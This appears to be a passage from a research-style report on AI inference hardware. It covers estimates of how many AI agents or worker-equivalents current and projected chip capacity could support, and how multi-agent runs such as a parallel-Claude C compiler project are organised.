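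In a small server the weights take up a larger share of the memory, so extra memory increases the room for cache by a larger proportion. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, on groups of eight Nvidia B200s and eight B300s. The B300s have 50% more memory but could cache nearly twice as many tokens, about 43 million compared with 22 million, because both groups had to hold the same weights first. By the first formula, the weights and other fixed data must have filled nearly half the B200s' memory.

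Agents depend heavily on the context cache. An agent typically reads a file or runs a command, adds the result to its context and calls the model again to choose the next step, perhaps hundreds of times in a session. In the DeepSeek runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 tokens of output. Nearly all the input was text from earlier turns, which doesn't need to be prefilled again as long as it is still cached.

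The memory has to be large enough to keep each session's context. With 384 sessions open on the eight B300s, Quilici and colleagues found that 91% of the context was still in the chips' own memory when a request needed it. On the B200s, with only 196 sessions open, 73% was still in the chips' memory and nearly 20% was in the server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower. The rest had to go through prefill again. Keeping caches in ordinary memory works well up to a point, but on the older H200, heavy use of it led to unreasonable delays as the number of users grew.

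The software must also send each request to the chip that holds the right cache. In a test with another model, MiniMax M3, four chips each kept a separate quarter of the caches. When a session's request went to the wrong chip, that chip had to prefill the whole context again, even at 300,000 tokens. The chips reused 29% of the context but could have reused 96%.

*Speculative decoding* partly avoids the limit of generating one token at a time. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match what it would have generated. One reading of the weights and caches can then produce several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that good versions triple decode output and multiply total output by 1.6 to 2, since prefill doesn't get faster. In the worked example with the corrections for real hardware, a threefold gain would raise the number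 of instances at 35 tokens a second from about 700 to about 2,700. The gain shrinks when the processors are already busy, because checking guesses takes extra arithmetic.

Some operators run prefill and decode on separate chips. A long new prompt then can't delay the instances that are generating text, and each group of chips can use a batch size that suits its stage. Quilici and colleagues report that Nvidia's most competitive set-ups for DeepSeek V4 Pro use this arrangement. On AMD's MI355X, the version they tested did slightly better than the ordinary arrangement at high loads and worse where speed mattered most. The gain seems to depend heavily on the software.

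Agents also wait for their tools. Other instances can use the processors during that time, so a rack can keep more sessions open than it has instances writing. But the waiting agent's cache still occupies memory unless the software moves or deletes it. Waiting takes up a larger share of an agent's time when the model writes faster. At 30 tokens a second, a 413-token answer takes 14 seconds, and a one-second wait for a tool adds little. At 160 tokens a second, the answer takes 2.6 seconds, and the same wait is more than a quarter of the combined time.

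Most tools run on ordinary processors (CPUs). Tom's Hardware's *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack* relays an argument by the chip designer Arm that adding agents has limited benefit if the AI chips end up waiting for the CPUs. Arm sells a CPU for this work, but the argument is sound, because a developer that runs many thousands of coding agents also needs many thousands of environments in which they can execute their code.

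### Counting agents on real hardware

Too many factors affect how many agents a chip can serve for calculation alone to settle the number. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, published *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, which presents a benchmark that measures this number directly. The company recorded agents solving issues in public software projects, for up to 200 turns per session, and the benchmark replays these sessions on the hardware under test. The requests have between 5,000 and 131,000 input tokens, with a mean of about 27,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the replay pauses for a realistic time instead of running the agents' tools, with a median pause of about one second and a maximum of five.

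At launch, the benchmark had three speed targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. Three quarters of the requests had to reach the target speed, and 95% had to receive their first token within 10, 5 and 3 seconds respectively. The test doubled the number of agents until the hardware missed a target, then searched for the largest number that still passed.

Nvidia's account of the results gives 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a chip from the H100's generation with more memory. Nvidia says these results are at 30 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis had no such target. Another Nvidia announcement gives targets of 20 and 60 tokens a second, so the counts are probably for the target of 20.

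A factor of 41 between two chips just over one generation apart is somewhat suspicious. Nvidia tuned and submitted the software for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and says the H200 may have more room for improvement. But the first formula gives good reason to expect a large gap, because DeepSeek's weights leave little of an H200 server's memory free for caches. Quilici and colleagues also attribute the H200's poor performance under heavy load to a lack of memory.

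The gap per megawatt is smaller, at 61,400 agents against 2,600, because the GB300 draws more power. These figures count only the power drawn by the chips and their memory, not by CPUs, networking or cooling. If a GB300 and its share of the server draw about as much as a GB200 and its share, or 2.09 kilowatts, a megawatt of computing equipment would run only about 27,500 agents.

The links between chips seem to matter almost as much as the chips. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) cites a figure of 21,053 agents per megawatt for the B300, which is from the same generation as the GB300 but sits in smaller servers. The rack of 72 served about three times as many agents for the same power. A large rack can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip has fewer weights to read and more memory free for caches. But in the tests by Quilici and colleagues with MiniMax M3,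 the smaller servers gave more output per dollar than the racks, partly because the software that assigns requests to chips couldn't keep up.

At 57.5 agents per chip, a GB300 rack would serve 4,140 agents, almost the same number as in the worked example. The agreement is a coincidence, because AgentPerf's contexts are much shorter than 140,000 tokens and DeepSeek is a different model. Artificial Analysis has since changed its presentation and now publishes the whole curve of total output against speed per request.

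SemiAnalysis runs the other main set of tests, InferenceX, on more than 1,000 chips of many kinds. *About InferenceX* describes its agent test, AgentX, which is based on recordings of real coding sessions. The firm replaced the private text with invented text but kept the lengths, the pauses and the moments when an agent started helpers. AgentX counts a session and any helpers it has started as one. A test with 384 sessions can therefore have more than 384 requests running at once, or far fewer if many sessions are paused.

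AgentX's contexts are also several times as long as AgentPerf's, so one agent does not represent the same load in both tests. The eight B300s with 384 sessions served 48 sessions per chip, each with roughly 110,000 tokens of context. AgentX also puts a unique marker at the start of each session so that sessions can't reuse each other's caches. A developer that starts thousands of instances from the same long instructions could store them once, and so might fit in more instances than the AgentX results imply.

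### A measure of the world's capacity for agents

Benchmarks cover a limited number of chips and models, and the usual unit for whole fleets, the H100-equivalent, ignores memory. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip could serve at once. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each request in the calculation has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

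By this index, one GB300 equals eight H200s, but a Blackwell chip such as the GB200 counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents. A developer with newer chips can therefore run about three times as many long-context agents as one with the same number of H100-equivalents in older chips. Converting the capacity estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and the others into numbers of instances requires knowing which chips each developer has.

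The index describes what the hardware could do, without accounting for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the modelled output. Comparisons between chips would still hold if every chip fell short by half, but there is little reason to expect equal shortfalls. Quilici and colleagues note that almost nobody has tuned the software for Kimi K3 on H100-generation chips, so those may fall even further short.

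*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The difference comes mostly from Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73% of the capacity to run agents in mid-2026 but only half of the peak 8-bit capacity. In May, before the index existed, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year.

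Total capacity for agents probably won't keep growing 4.6 times a year. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so new supply was already growing more slowly than the total. The increase in capacity per chip from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. In Epoch AI's model, the next chip, Vera Rubin, has about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

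Nvidia claims a much larger gain for Vera Rubin, with up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on AgentX. That figure is for 160 tokens a second per user, a speed the older rack has trouble reaching. In the worked example with the corrections for real hardware, 160 tokens a second would leave 1.25 milliseconds per token for reading memory, but reading the weights alone takes 2.9. Speculative decoding eases the problem, but near the older system's speed limit, a moderately faster system can serve many users while the older one serves almost none. For agents that can run at 30 tokens a second, Vera Rubin's advantage is likely to be much closer to Epoch AI's estimate.

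## How many instances the capacity could run, and how many workers that equals

Published estimates of the AI workforce range from about 100,000 workers at one company to nearly two billion agents worldwide. They all divide a stock of computing capacity by the amount that one copy, or one worker, is assumed to need. The estimates include different chips, but they disagree mostly because they assume different amounts per copy or worker. They also use different units, since some count running sessions and others count the people whose work those sessions could do.

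### Copies on the training cluster

Holden Karnofsky estimated several hundred million copies by assuming that a model would run on the chips that had trained it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same reasoning to an actual model, OpenAI's GPT-4. He estimated that its training took 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, so the cluster performed about 3 × 10^18 operations per second. He inferred from the size of the run that the model had about 500 billion parameters and so needed 10^12 operations per token. The cluster could therefore generate 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Davidson chose 10 as a generous estimate of everything one person thinks, says and writes in a second.

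Davidson expected each new generation to run in ten times as many copies as the one before. If the next model has ten times the parameters and is trained on ten times the data, training takes a hundred times the compute, but generating each token takes only ten times as much. A cluster that finishes the training in the same 115 days could run 3 million copies of GPT-5, and the next generation's cluster could run 30 million copies of GPT-6. Models haven't grown that way. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, fewer than Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

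An estimate based on the training cluster can also understate how many copies a developer could run today, because the final training run may use only a small share of the developer's chips. Assuming that generating text keeps processors as busy as training does overstates how many copies a given cluster can run, because processors spend much of their time waiting for memory when they generate text.

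### Dividing by the brain

Another approach is to compare the chips' computing capacity with that of the human brain, ignoring how today's models work. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. Epoch AI estimates that the chips running OpenAI's models in autumn 2025 could do about 10^25 operations a day. At Carlsmith's rate, that is enough for roughly 100,000 workers running around the clock, which equals about 350,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

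Current models need far less computation than the brain estimate. At the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at 380 words or about 500 tokens a minute, GPT-5 would need between 0.8 and 5 trillion operations per second. The brain estimate is 200 to 1,200 times higher, so it is a poor guide to how many GPT-5 sessions OpenAI could run. It could still be relevant to a future system that can do everything a person can, if that system needs much more computation than current models.

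### Counting tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its models could already do. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e at the time (90% interval: 0.8 to 1.4 million) and ran models on about 44% of them, or 480,000. Epoch AI assumed that these chips achieved 5% to 30% of their peak speed, and so arrived at 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, GPT-5 could then generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

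Epoch AI reached a similar number from usage figures. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI expected about 4 billion by September. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, to which Epoch AI added 25% for customers whose software calls the model directly. Its combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, which Epoch AI took as a sign that its estimate was about right. This is only a loose check, because Google's total very likely includes input as well as output tokens.

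A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through roughly 182,000 words in an eight-hour working day, or around 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

Epoch AI's other conversion avoids that assumption by using tests from METR, an organisation that times people on software tasks, such as finding the fault in a program, and gives AI models the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens equal a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million workers.

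Epoch AI combines the two conversions and gets a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is about 70 times the brain estimate for the same chips. Better information about OpenAI's chips would hardly narrow the interval, since the high and low estimates of its fleet differ by less than a factor of two, while the estimates of tokens in a human working day range from 240,000 to 8 million. The median is also close to the result of the METR conversion alone, so the 7 million figure is doubtful if METR's software tasks don't represent office work in general.

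Even 400,000 would be about 40 times the total staff of the frontier developers, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, including many who are not researchers. The estimate is also a year old. By December 2025 OpenAI was using very roughly 900,000 H100e to serve customers, which would nearly double the result if nothing else had changed.

### Counting sessions per chip

The newest estimate, from Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2 October 2026), uses measurements of how many agents a chip can serve instead of tokens. Li and Bye project shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips the industry can make. They then calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 this memory would supply, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

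On today's most capable models, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so one agent equals 4.2 employees and the total is 33 to 167 million agents. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheaper Chinese model, Li and Bye estimate about 1.9 billion agents, with the working hours of 8 billion people. Epoch AI has since described the figure of nearly 2 billion as an upper bound that assumes cheap models. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

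Nvidia reported benchmark results of 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300. If Li and Bye used that number, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s, or some 84 million H100e. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. That forecast counts all the AI chips in existence, while Li and Bye's counts what the memory supply allows in three years, but the two are close enough to make 33 million GB300s plausible. Some of the chips may start work later, because Li and Bye don't account for delays in building data centres.

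This estimate is for the whole world. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had about 11% of the capacity operating at the end of 2025. With the same share of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate, it could run 3.6 to 18 million agents on top models if it served no one else and trained no models. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their shares, so a leading developer's number could be higher.

### Copies that work faster than people

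The scenario *AI 2027* gives more weight to speed than these estimates do. Its 200,000 copies match 50,000 coders working at 30 times normal speed, which equals 1.5 million coders at normal speed, or 7.5 per copy. The AI Futures Project calculates the capacity for such research agents from memory bandwidth, which usually limits text generation, rather than from arithmetic speed.

The speed in *AI 2027*, 30 times that of human thought, would be about 250 tokens a second. The benchmark behind the 57.5 agents per chip probably required only 20, or about 2.4 times human speed. In the earlier Kimi K2.6 example, a rack running only 100 instances reached 93 tokens a second for each after correction for real hardware, or 11 times human speed. To reach 250 on such hardware, a developer would have to run fewer than 100 copies per rack or use speculative decoding. The copies might also need fewer tokens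 than a person to write the same program, in which case they could work 30 times as fast while generating fewer than 250 tokens a second.

The table compares the results. The number of agents per chip on top models is an inference from Li and Bye's totals.

| Method | Capacity | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster (Davidson) | GPT-4's cluster, 3 × 10^18 operations per second | 10^13 operations per second for each copy | 300,000 copies |
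| Brain (Epoch AI) | OpenAI's inference chips, 10^25 operations a day | 10^15 operations per second | About 100,000 workers |
| Tokens, by thinking speed (Epoch AI) | OpenAI, 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 tokens per human day | 80 million workers |
| Tokens, by METR's tasks (Epoch AI) | OpenAI, 19 trillion tokens a day | 0.8–8 million tokens per human day | 2.4–24 million workers |
| Sessions per chip, top models (Li and Bye) | Chips the world could make in 2025–2027 | About 1–5 agents per chip | 33–167 million agents |
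| Sessions per chip, DeepSeek V4 Pro (Li and Bye) | Chips the world could make in 2025–2027 | Probably 57.5 agents per chip | 1.9 billion agents |
| *AI 2027* scenario | A fictional company in 2027 | Memory bandwidth per copy | 200,000 copies |

### What 300,000 instances would need

Davidson's figure of 300,000 copies is a useful test case because these discussions most often refer to "hundreds of thousands of copies." Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* also reports 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300. At that rate, 300,000 agents need about 5,200 chips, or 73 racks. If a GB300 draws about as much power as a GB200, the computing equipment would need about 11 megawatts.

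Li and Bye's totals imply that the same hardware can run 11 to 57 times as many DeepSeek agents as top-model agents. The agents that need 5,200 GB300s on DeepSeek would therefore need roughly 60,000 to 300,000 on a top model, or one chip for every one to five agents.

The two results are comparable only if Li and Bye assumed the same number of chips for both kinds of model. They seem to have done so, since they write that "that same hardware" could support billions of agents on more efficient models. But the 1.9 billion figure uses their central hardware assumption, while the range for top models may also include higher and lower assumptions. If so, part of the fivefold range reflects uncertainty about memory supply, and the true range of agents per chip is narrower than one to five. Both results also depend on Nvidia's figure of 57.5, which the company achieved with its own tuned software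 and fairly short contexts. With longer contexts or a higher speed, 300,000 agents would need more chips on either kind of model.

Prices suggest a smaller gap in running costs between cheap and expensive models, at least in one case. In spring 2026, OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot sold close to cost, so GPT-5.5 may have cost nearly four times as much to run. The gap may be different between DeepSeek and the current top model, which is no longer GPT-5.5.

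It is better to express the chips as a share of OpenAI's capacity in GB300s than in H100-equivalents, which ignore memory. Epoch AI's assumed mix of chips for December 2025 implies a fleet of about 430,000 Blackwells and 640,000 chips of the H100's generation. By Epoch AI's newer index for long-context agents, a GB300 is worth eight of the older H200s. Even if every Blackwell were as good as a GB300, the fleet would equal only about 510,000 GB300s.

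Running 300,000 instances of DeepSeek V4 Pro would have taken about 1% of that fleet. Running as many instances of a top model would have taken at least 12% and perhaps nearly 60%, which OpenAI could not have spared without cutting service to customers or giving up much of its research. If OpenAI's fleet passes 5 million H100e by the end of 2026 and all the added chips are Blackwells, 300,000 instances of a top model would take between 3% and 17% of it. A leading developer could therefore run hundreds of thousands of top-model agents in late 2026 without devoting most of its capacity to them, but running millions would be difficult.

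### From instances to workers

The number of workers these 300,000 instances equal depends on the conversion method. By hours alone, they equal about 1.3 million full-time employees. If each instance continuously generates 20 tokens a second, it produces 1.7 million tokens a day, or about 520 billion across all instances. At the speed of human thought, producing that many tokens would take 2.2 million workers. Measured on METR's tasks, the instances equal between 65,000 and 650,000 workers, so an instance running around the clock may do less than one person does in an eight-hour day. Any time that agents spend waiting for tools or new input would lower all of these figures.

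METR's range is based on GPT-5 doing software tasks, and the number of tokens per task varies widely between kinds of work. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use if their thinking were counted in tokens. Models are also cheap on the tasks they do well. Epoch AI estimates that debugging some code costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer who takes an hour.

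AI agents still can't do many tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%.

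Other tests of office work had similar results. Fable 5 also led a benchmark of 91 knowledge-work tasks described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, but it fully solved only 3% of them. A result with one missing detail doesn't count as fully solved, though it may still save somebody time. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

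When an agent is only partly reliable, somebody has to spend time finding the good results. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and an agent succeeds 15.8% of the time. If attempts are independent, the agent needs 6.3 of them on average. A person who spends an hour checking each one spends 6.3 hours, so the agent saves less than two. The saving may be smaller still, because an agent that fails at a task once is likely to fail again for the same reason. Tasks with an automatic check, such as a program that must pass a set of tests, avoid most of this human checking. This is one reason why the number of digital workers is closer to the number of useful ones in software than in other fields.

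The Decoder also reports that weak models overlook files or produce unusable output, while strong models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that they could have found only by combining several documents. Reviewers take longer to notice these omissions. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the jobs that would take a person four to eight hours.

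Converting AI instances into a number of workers is easiest to defend for a system that is at least as good as people at everything. Such a system could do any job, and the count would be a lower bound because the system might be far better than people at some parts of the work. Today's models do some tasks at a tiny fraction of the human cost and fail at others entirely. "Seven million workers" therefore describes how much OpenAI could do in a day of the tasks its models can handle, and no company could use those models to fill all its jobs.

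### Fewer and more capable instances at first

Developers might not be able to run many instances of an AI that matches the best human experts at first. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that the first such AI may reach that level only by reasoning at length or making many attempts at each task, which leaves less computation for other instances.

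Greenblatt gives an example based on OpenAI's spending on compute, which was about $5 billion a year, or $570,000 an hour, when he wrote. He expected this to triple every year, reaching about $15 million an hour after three years. He supposes that a top expert costs $300 an hour and that the first equally good AI costs ten times as much, or $3,000. At that price, $15 million an hour would pay for 5,000 such AIs. They would work about four times as many hours as people, so they would match 20,000 experts. Karnofsky's and Davidson's methods had given tens or hundreds of millions for AI at this level.

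OpenAI's spending has since followed Greenblatt's assumption closely. Its 2026 compute budget of $50 billion comes to $5.7 million an hour, enough at his price for AI work equal to that of about 7,600 experts. That price rests on his supposition that the AI costs ten times as much as the expert. If it cost a tenth as much as the expert, the same budget would pay for the equivalent of 760,000.

Current prices show that better work costs more. In the benchmark reported by The Decoder, a task cost about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and over $31 with Fable 5, a difference of more than 800 times. Some of that difference is profit, and DeepSeek's answers were worse. But a developer that needs Fable 5's quality can't count on running as many instances as DeepSeek's price would suggest.

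The shortage might not last long. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained about a year and a half after GPT-4, was roughly 100 times cheaper and, in Greenblatt's judgement, perhaps about as capable overall. That is a twentyfold drop in cost per year, though he admits he chose a striking example. He expects costs to fall faster once AI speeds up the research. If they fell fiftyfold in a year, 20,000 expert-equivalents would become a million. In a later comment, he thought the shortage might last three months or less.

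One commenter replied that in this case the outcome would be much the same as if the experts had been plentiful from the start. Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that by the time expert-level AI is cheap, the money that once paid for a single expert-level instance could pay for one that is much better than any human. A developer would then have both many expert-level instances and a few superhuman ones. He also acknowledged that a developer might choose not to run the expensive instances, because using less computation per task lets it finish more tasks or finish them sooner.

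### Whether there would be enough work

A developer will run as many instances as its capacity allows only if there is enough work for them. In spring 2026, demand seemed to exceed capacity. Epoch AI calculated that the world's GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025, about 40% of all AI computing capacity, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which resemble the work of coding agents. At that rate, the chips would produce 43 trillion tokens a day, equal to the work of 5 to 54 million people based on METR's tasks.

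Epoch AI estimated demand from how heavily technology companies use AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. In a 2025 survey, 47% of developers used AI daily. If the same share of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers used AI at the Meta or Apple rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips would have had difficulty meeting that demand at the longest contexts.

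Demand also seemed to be growing faster than capacity. It was rising about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run a fixed model was rising 3.4-fold. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for tenfold growth is weak. The estimate is based on the total tokens that Google and other providers process, which include many short answers from small models, and prices changed during the period. Meta's use is also a doubtful guide to what an ordinary company will pay for. Still, rising rental prices for chips and Anthropic's limits on its customers are consistent with a shortage in 2026.

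The chips due by the end of 2027 could change this. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the total compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by then. For customers to buy that 20% with $1 trillion, prices would have to fall to 19% to 38% of their current level. This is quite possible, since the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, but the developers would then earn far less from each chip than current prices suggest. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will catch up or there will be a glut of agents.

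The number of people available to direct agents could also limit demand. In August 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher ran four agents at once. If all 30 million software engineers did the same during a 40-hour week, they would use the equivalent of about 29 million agents running around the clock, slightly fewer than the lowest estimate of 33 million for the end of 2027. Using more would require putting agents to work in other professions, or agents that can work for long periods without human direction.

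## How thousands of instances are organised to work on one task

Running ten thousand instances on one task requires dividing the task, passing information between instances and combining their results. Giving ten thousand customers an instance each requires none of this, because the conversations don't have to fit together. Developers organise instances working on one task in four main ways: they pick the best of several independent attempts, put a lead agent in charge of helpers, have equal agents work on a shared store of code, or let agents message each other freely.

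Nearly all the figures on large runs come from the companies that carried them out. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) covers two attempts at open problems in the mathematics of fluid motion.

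| Run | Agents | Duration | Cost | Human input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, February 2026 | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Goal, parts of the design, tests | 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux, with some help from an existing compiler |
| Euler equations, September 2026 | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not given separately | Choice of problem | A proof that the equations can break down |
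| Navier–Stokes equations, September 2026 | About 10,000 at once in the successful group | 88 hours, plus 17 for a machine-checked version | "Millions of dollars" | Choice of problem, assignment of agents, passing of ideas between groups | A proof that the equations can break down |

### Independent attempts and a selector

In the simplest arrangement, every instance works on the same task without access to the others' work. A test program, a vote among the answers or another model acting as judge then selects one result. The instances can't interfere with each other, and contradictions between their answers don't matter because only one answer is kept.

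If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give 99%. Attempts by instances of the same model are not really independent, though. If one instance fails because it lacks a necessary idea, all five hundred may well fail for the same reason.

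The selector also has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the selector accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. From 10,000 attempts, it will accept 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones. Running more attempts increases both numbers but doesn't improve the proportion.

Mathematics has an unusually good tool for picking out correct proofs in Lean, software that checks every step once someone has rewritten a proof as code. A model may produce thousands of flawed arguments on the way to a proof, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, and Lean will reject them all.

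Researchers usually judge a trading strategy by a backtest, which calculates how the strategy would have performed on past prices. This test is unreliable when many strategies are tried, because some worthless ones will do well by luck. Third Moment Research's trading research of October 2026, which used a claimed 10,000 agents, faces this problem on a large scale. The number of agents is not evidence that the strategies make money, and if anything it makes an impressive but meaningless backtest more likely.

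Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, describes a trading research system designed to prevent such false discoveries. A language model proposes strategies in a fixed format, and ordinary code tests them on data from three successive periods. The code can open the data for the last period only once. It also rejects duplicate proposals before testing them, since each test is another chance for a strategy to succeed by luck. One strategy had Sharpe ratios near 3 in the first two periods, which would be excellent, but its ratio fell to 0.26 in the last. (The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates.) Most of the other hypotheses also failed, and only two results survived. Zhang's system is a loop rather than many agents working in parallel, but ten thousand agents would need the same protection. If they could see results from the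 final period, they would start selecting strategies based on those results too.

### A lead agent with helpers

Independent attempts waste effort on a task that has separate parts. A lead agent can instead read the whole task, split it up and write a prompt for each helper. The helpers start with empty contexts, work on their parts and return short reports. The lead agent compares the reports, assigns more work where something is missing or contradictory, and combines the results.

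OpenAI sells a version of this as the "ultra" mode it introduced with GPT-5.6, in which the model uses helpers to speed up complex work. A user of the later GPT-6 Astra, writing in the newsletter Latent Space, reports that one main agent often managed 20 to 50 others in an AI engineering project. The main agent monitored its own runs and started and stopped them in waves. The writer puts the price at $100 for two days, compared with $200 to $1,000 a day for a person.

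A helper works only from the prompt the lead agent writes, and the lead agent receives only the report the helper sends back. If the lead agent divides the task badly, the combined result will be wrong even if every helper does its part well. The lead agent's context also limits the size of the team. If each report is 2,000 tokens long, a current model can handle the 100,000 tokens in 50 reports, but not the 20 million tokens in 10,000 reports.

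The obvious remedy is to add layers of supervising agents. If each agent can supervise at most 50 others, 10,000 workers need 200 supervisors, and those need 4 supervisors who report to the lead agent. A worker's discovery then reaches the lead agent through three successive reports. If each report has a 90% chance of preserving an important detail, more than a quarter of the important details are lost.

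### Equal agents on a shared repository

Carlini used no lead agent. Each of his 16 agents worked on its own copy of the compiler's code and regularly merged its changes into a shared repository using Git, a standard program for tracking changes. The agents could not message each other, so they learned from each other only through the code, files of notes on progress and failed approaches, and a folder of current tasks.

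An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into that folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another. After finishing a task, an agent fetched the others' latest changes, merged them with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Then a new session started with an empty context. Changes to the same code often conflicted, but Carlini found that Claude could usually resolve the conflicts.

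This worked well as long as many separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, the test could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files.

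InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes a project in which a human shaped the agents' work without directing them from minute to minute. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, and he changed these when he saw the agents going wrong. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block changes that damaged working code. He also gave some agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation.

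The agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions, at about $10 each. If all 16 ran throughout the two weeks, sessions averaged 2.7 hours and each agent wrote only about 7 tokens a second. Much of the time not spent writing presumably went on tests. Carlini found that Claude would spend hours running them if left alone, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample stayed the same for each agent, so it could notice when it had broken something, but varied between agents so that together they covered more of the tests.

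The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but Carlini acknowledges that the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. He also says it has to call GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The costs and session counts are Anthropic's own figures, but the code is public, so outsiders can judge the compiler. According to the programmer Simon Willison in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed it and was generally impressed.

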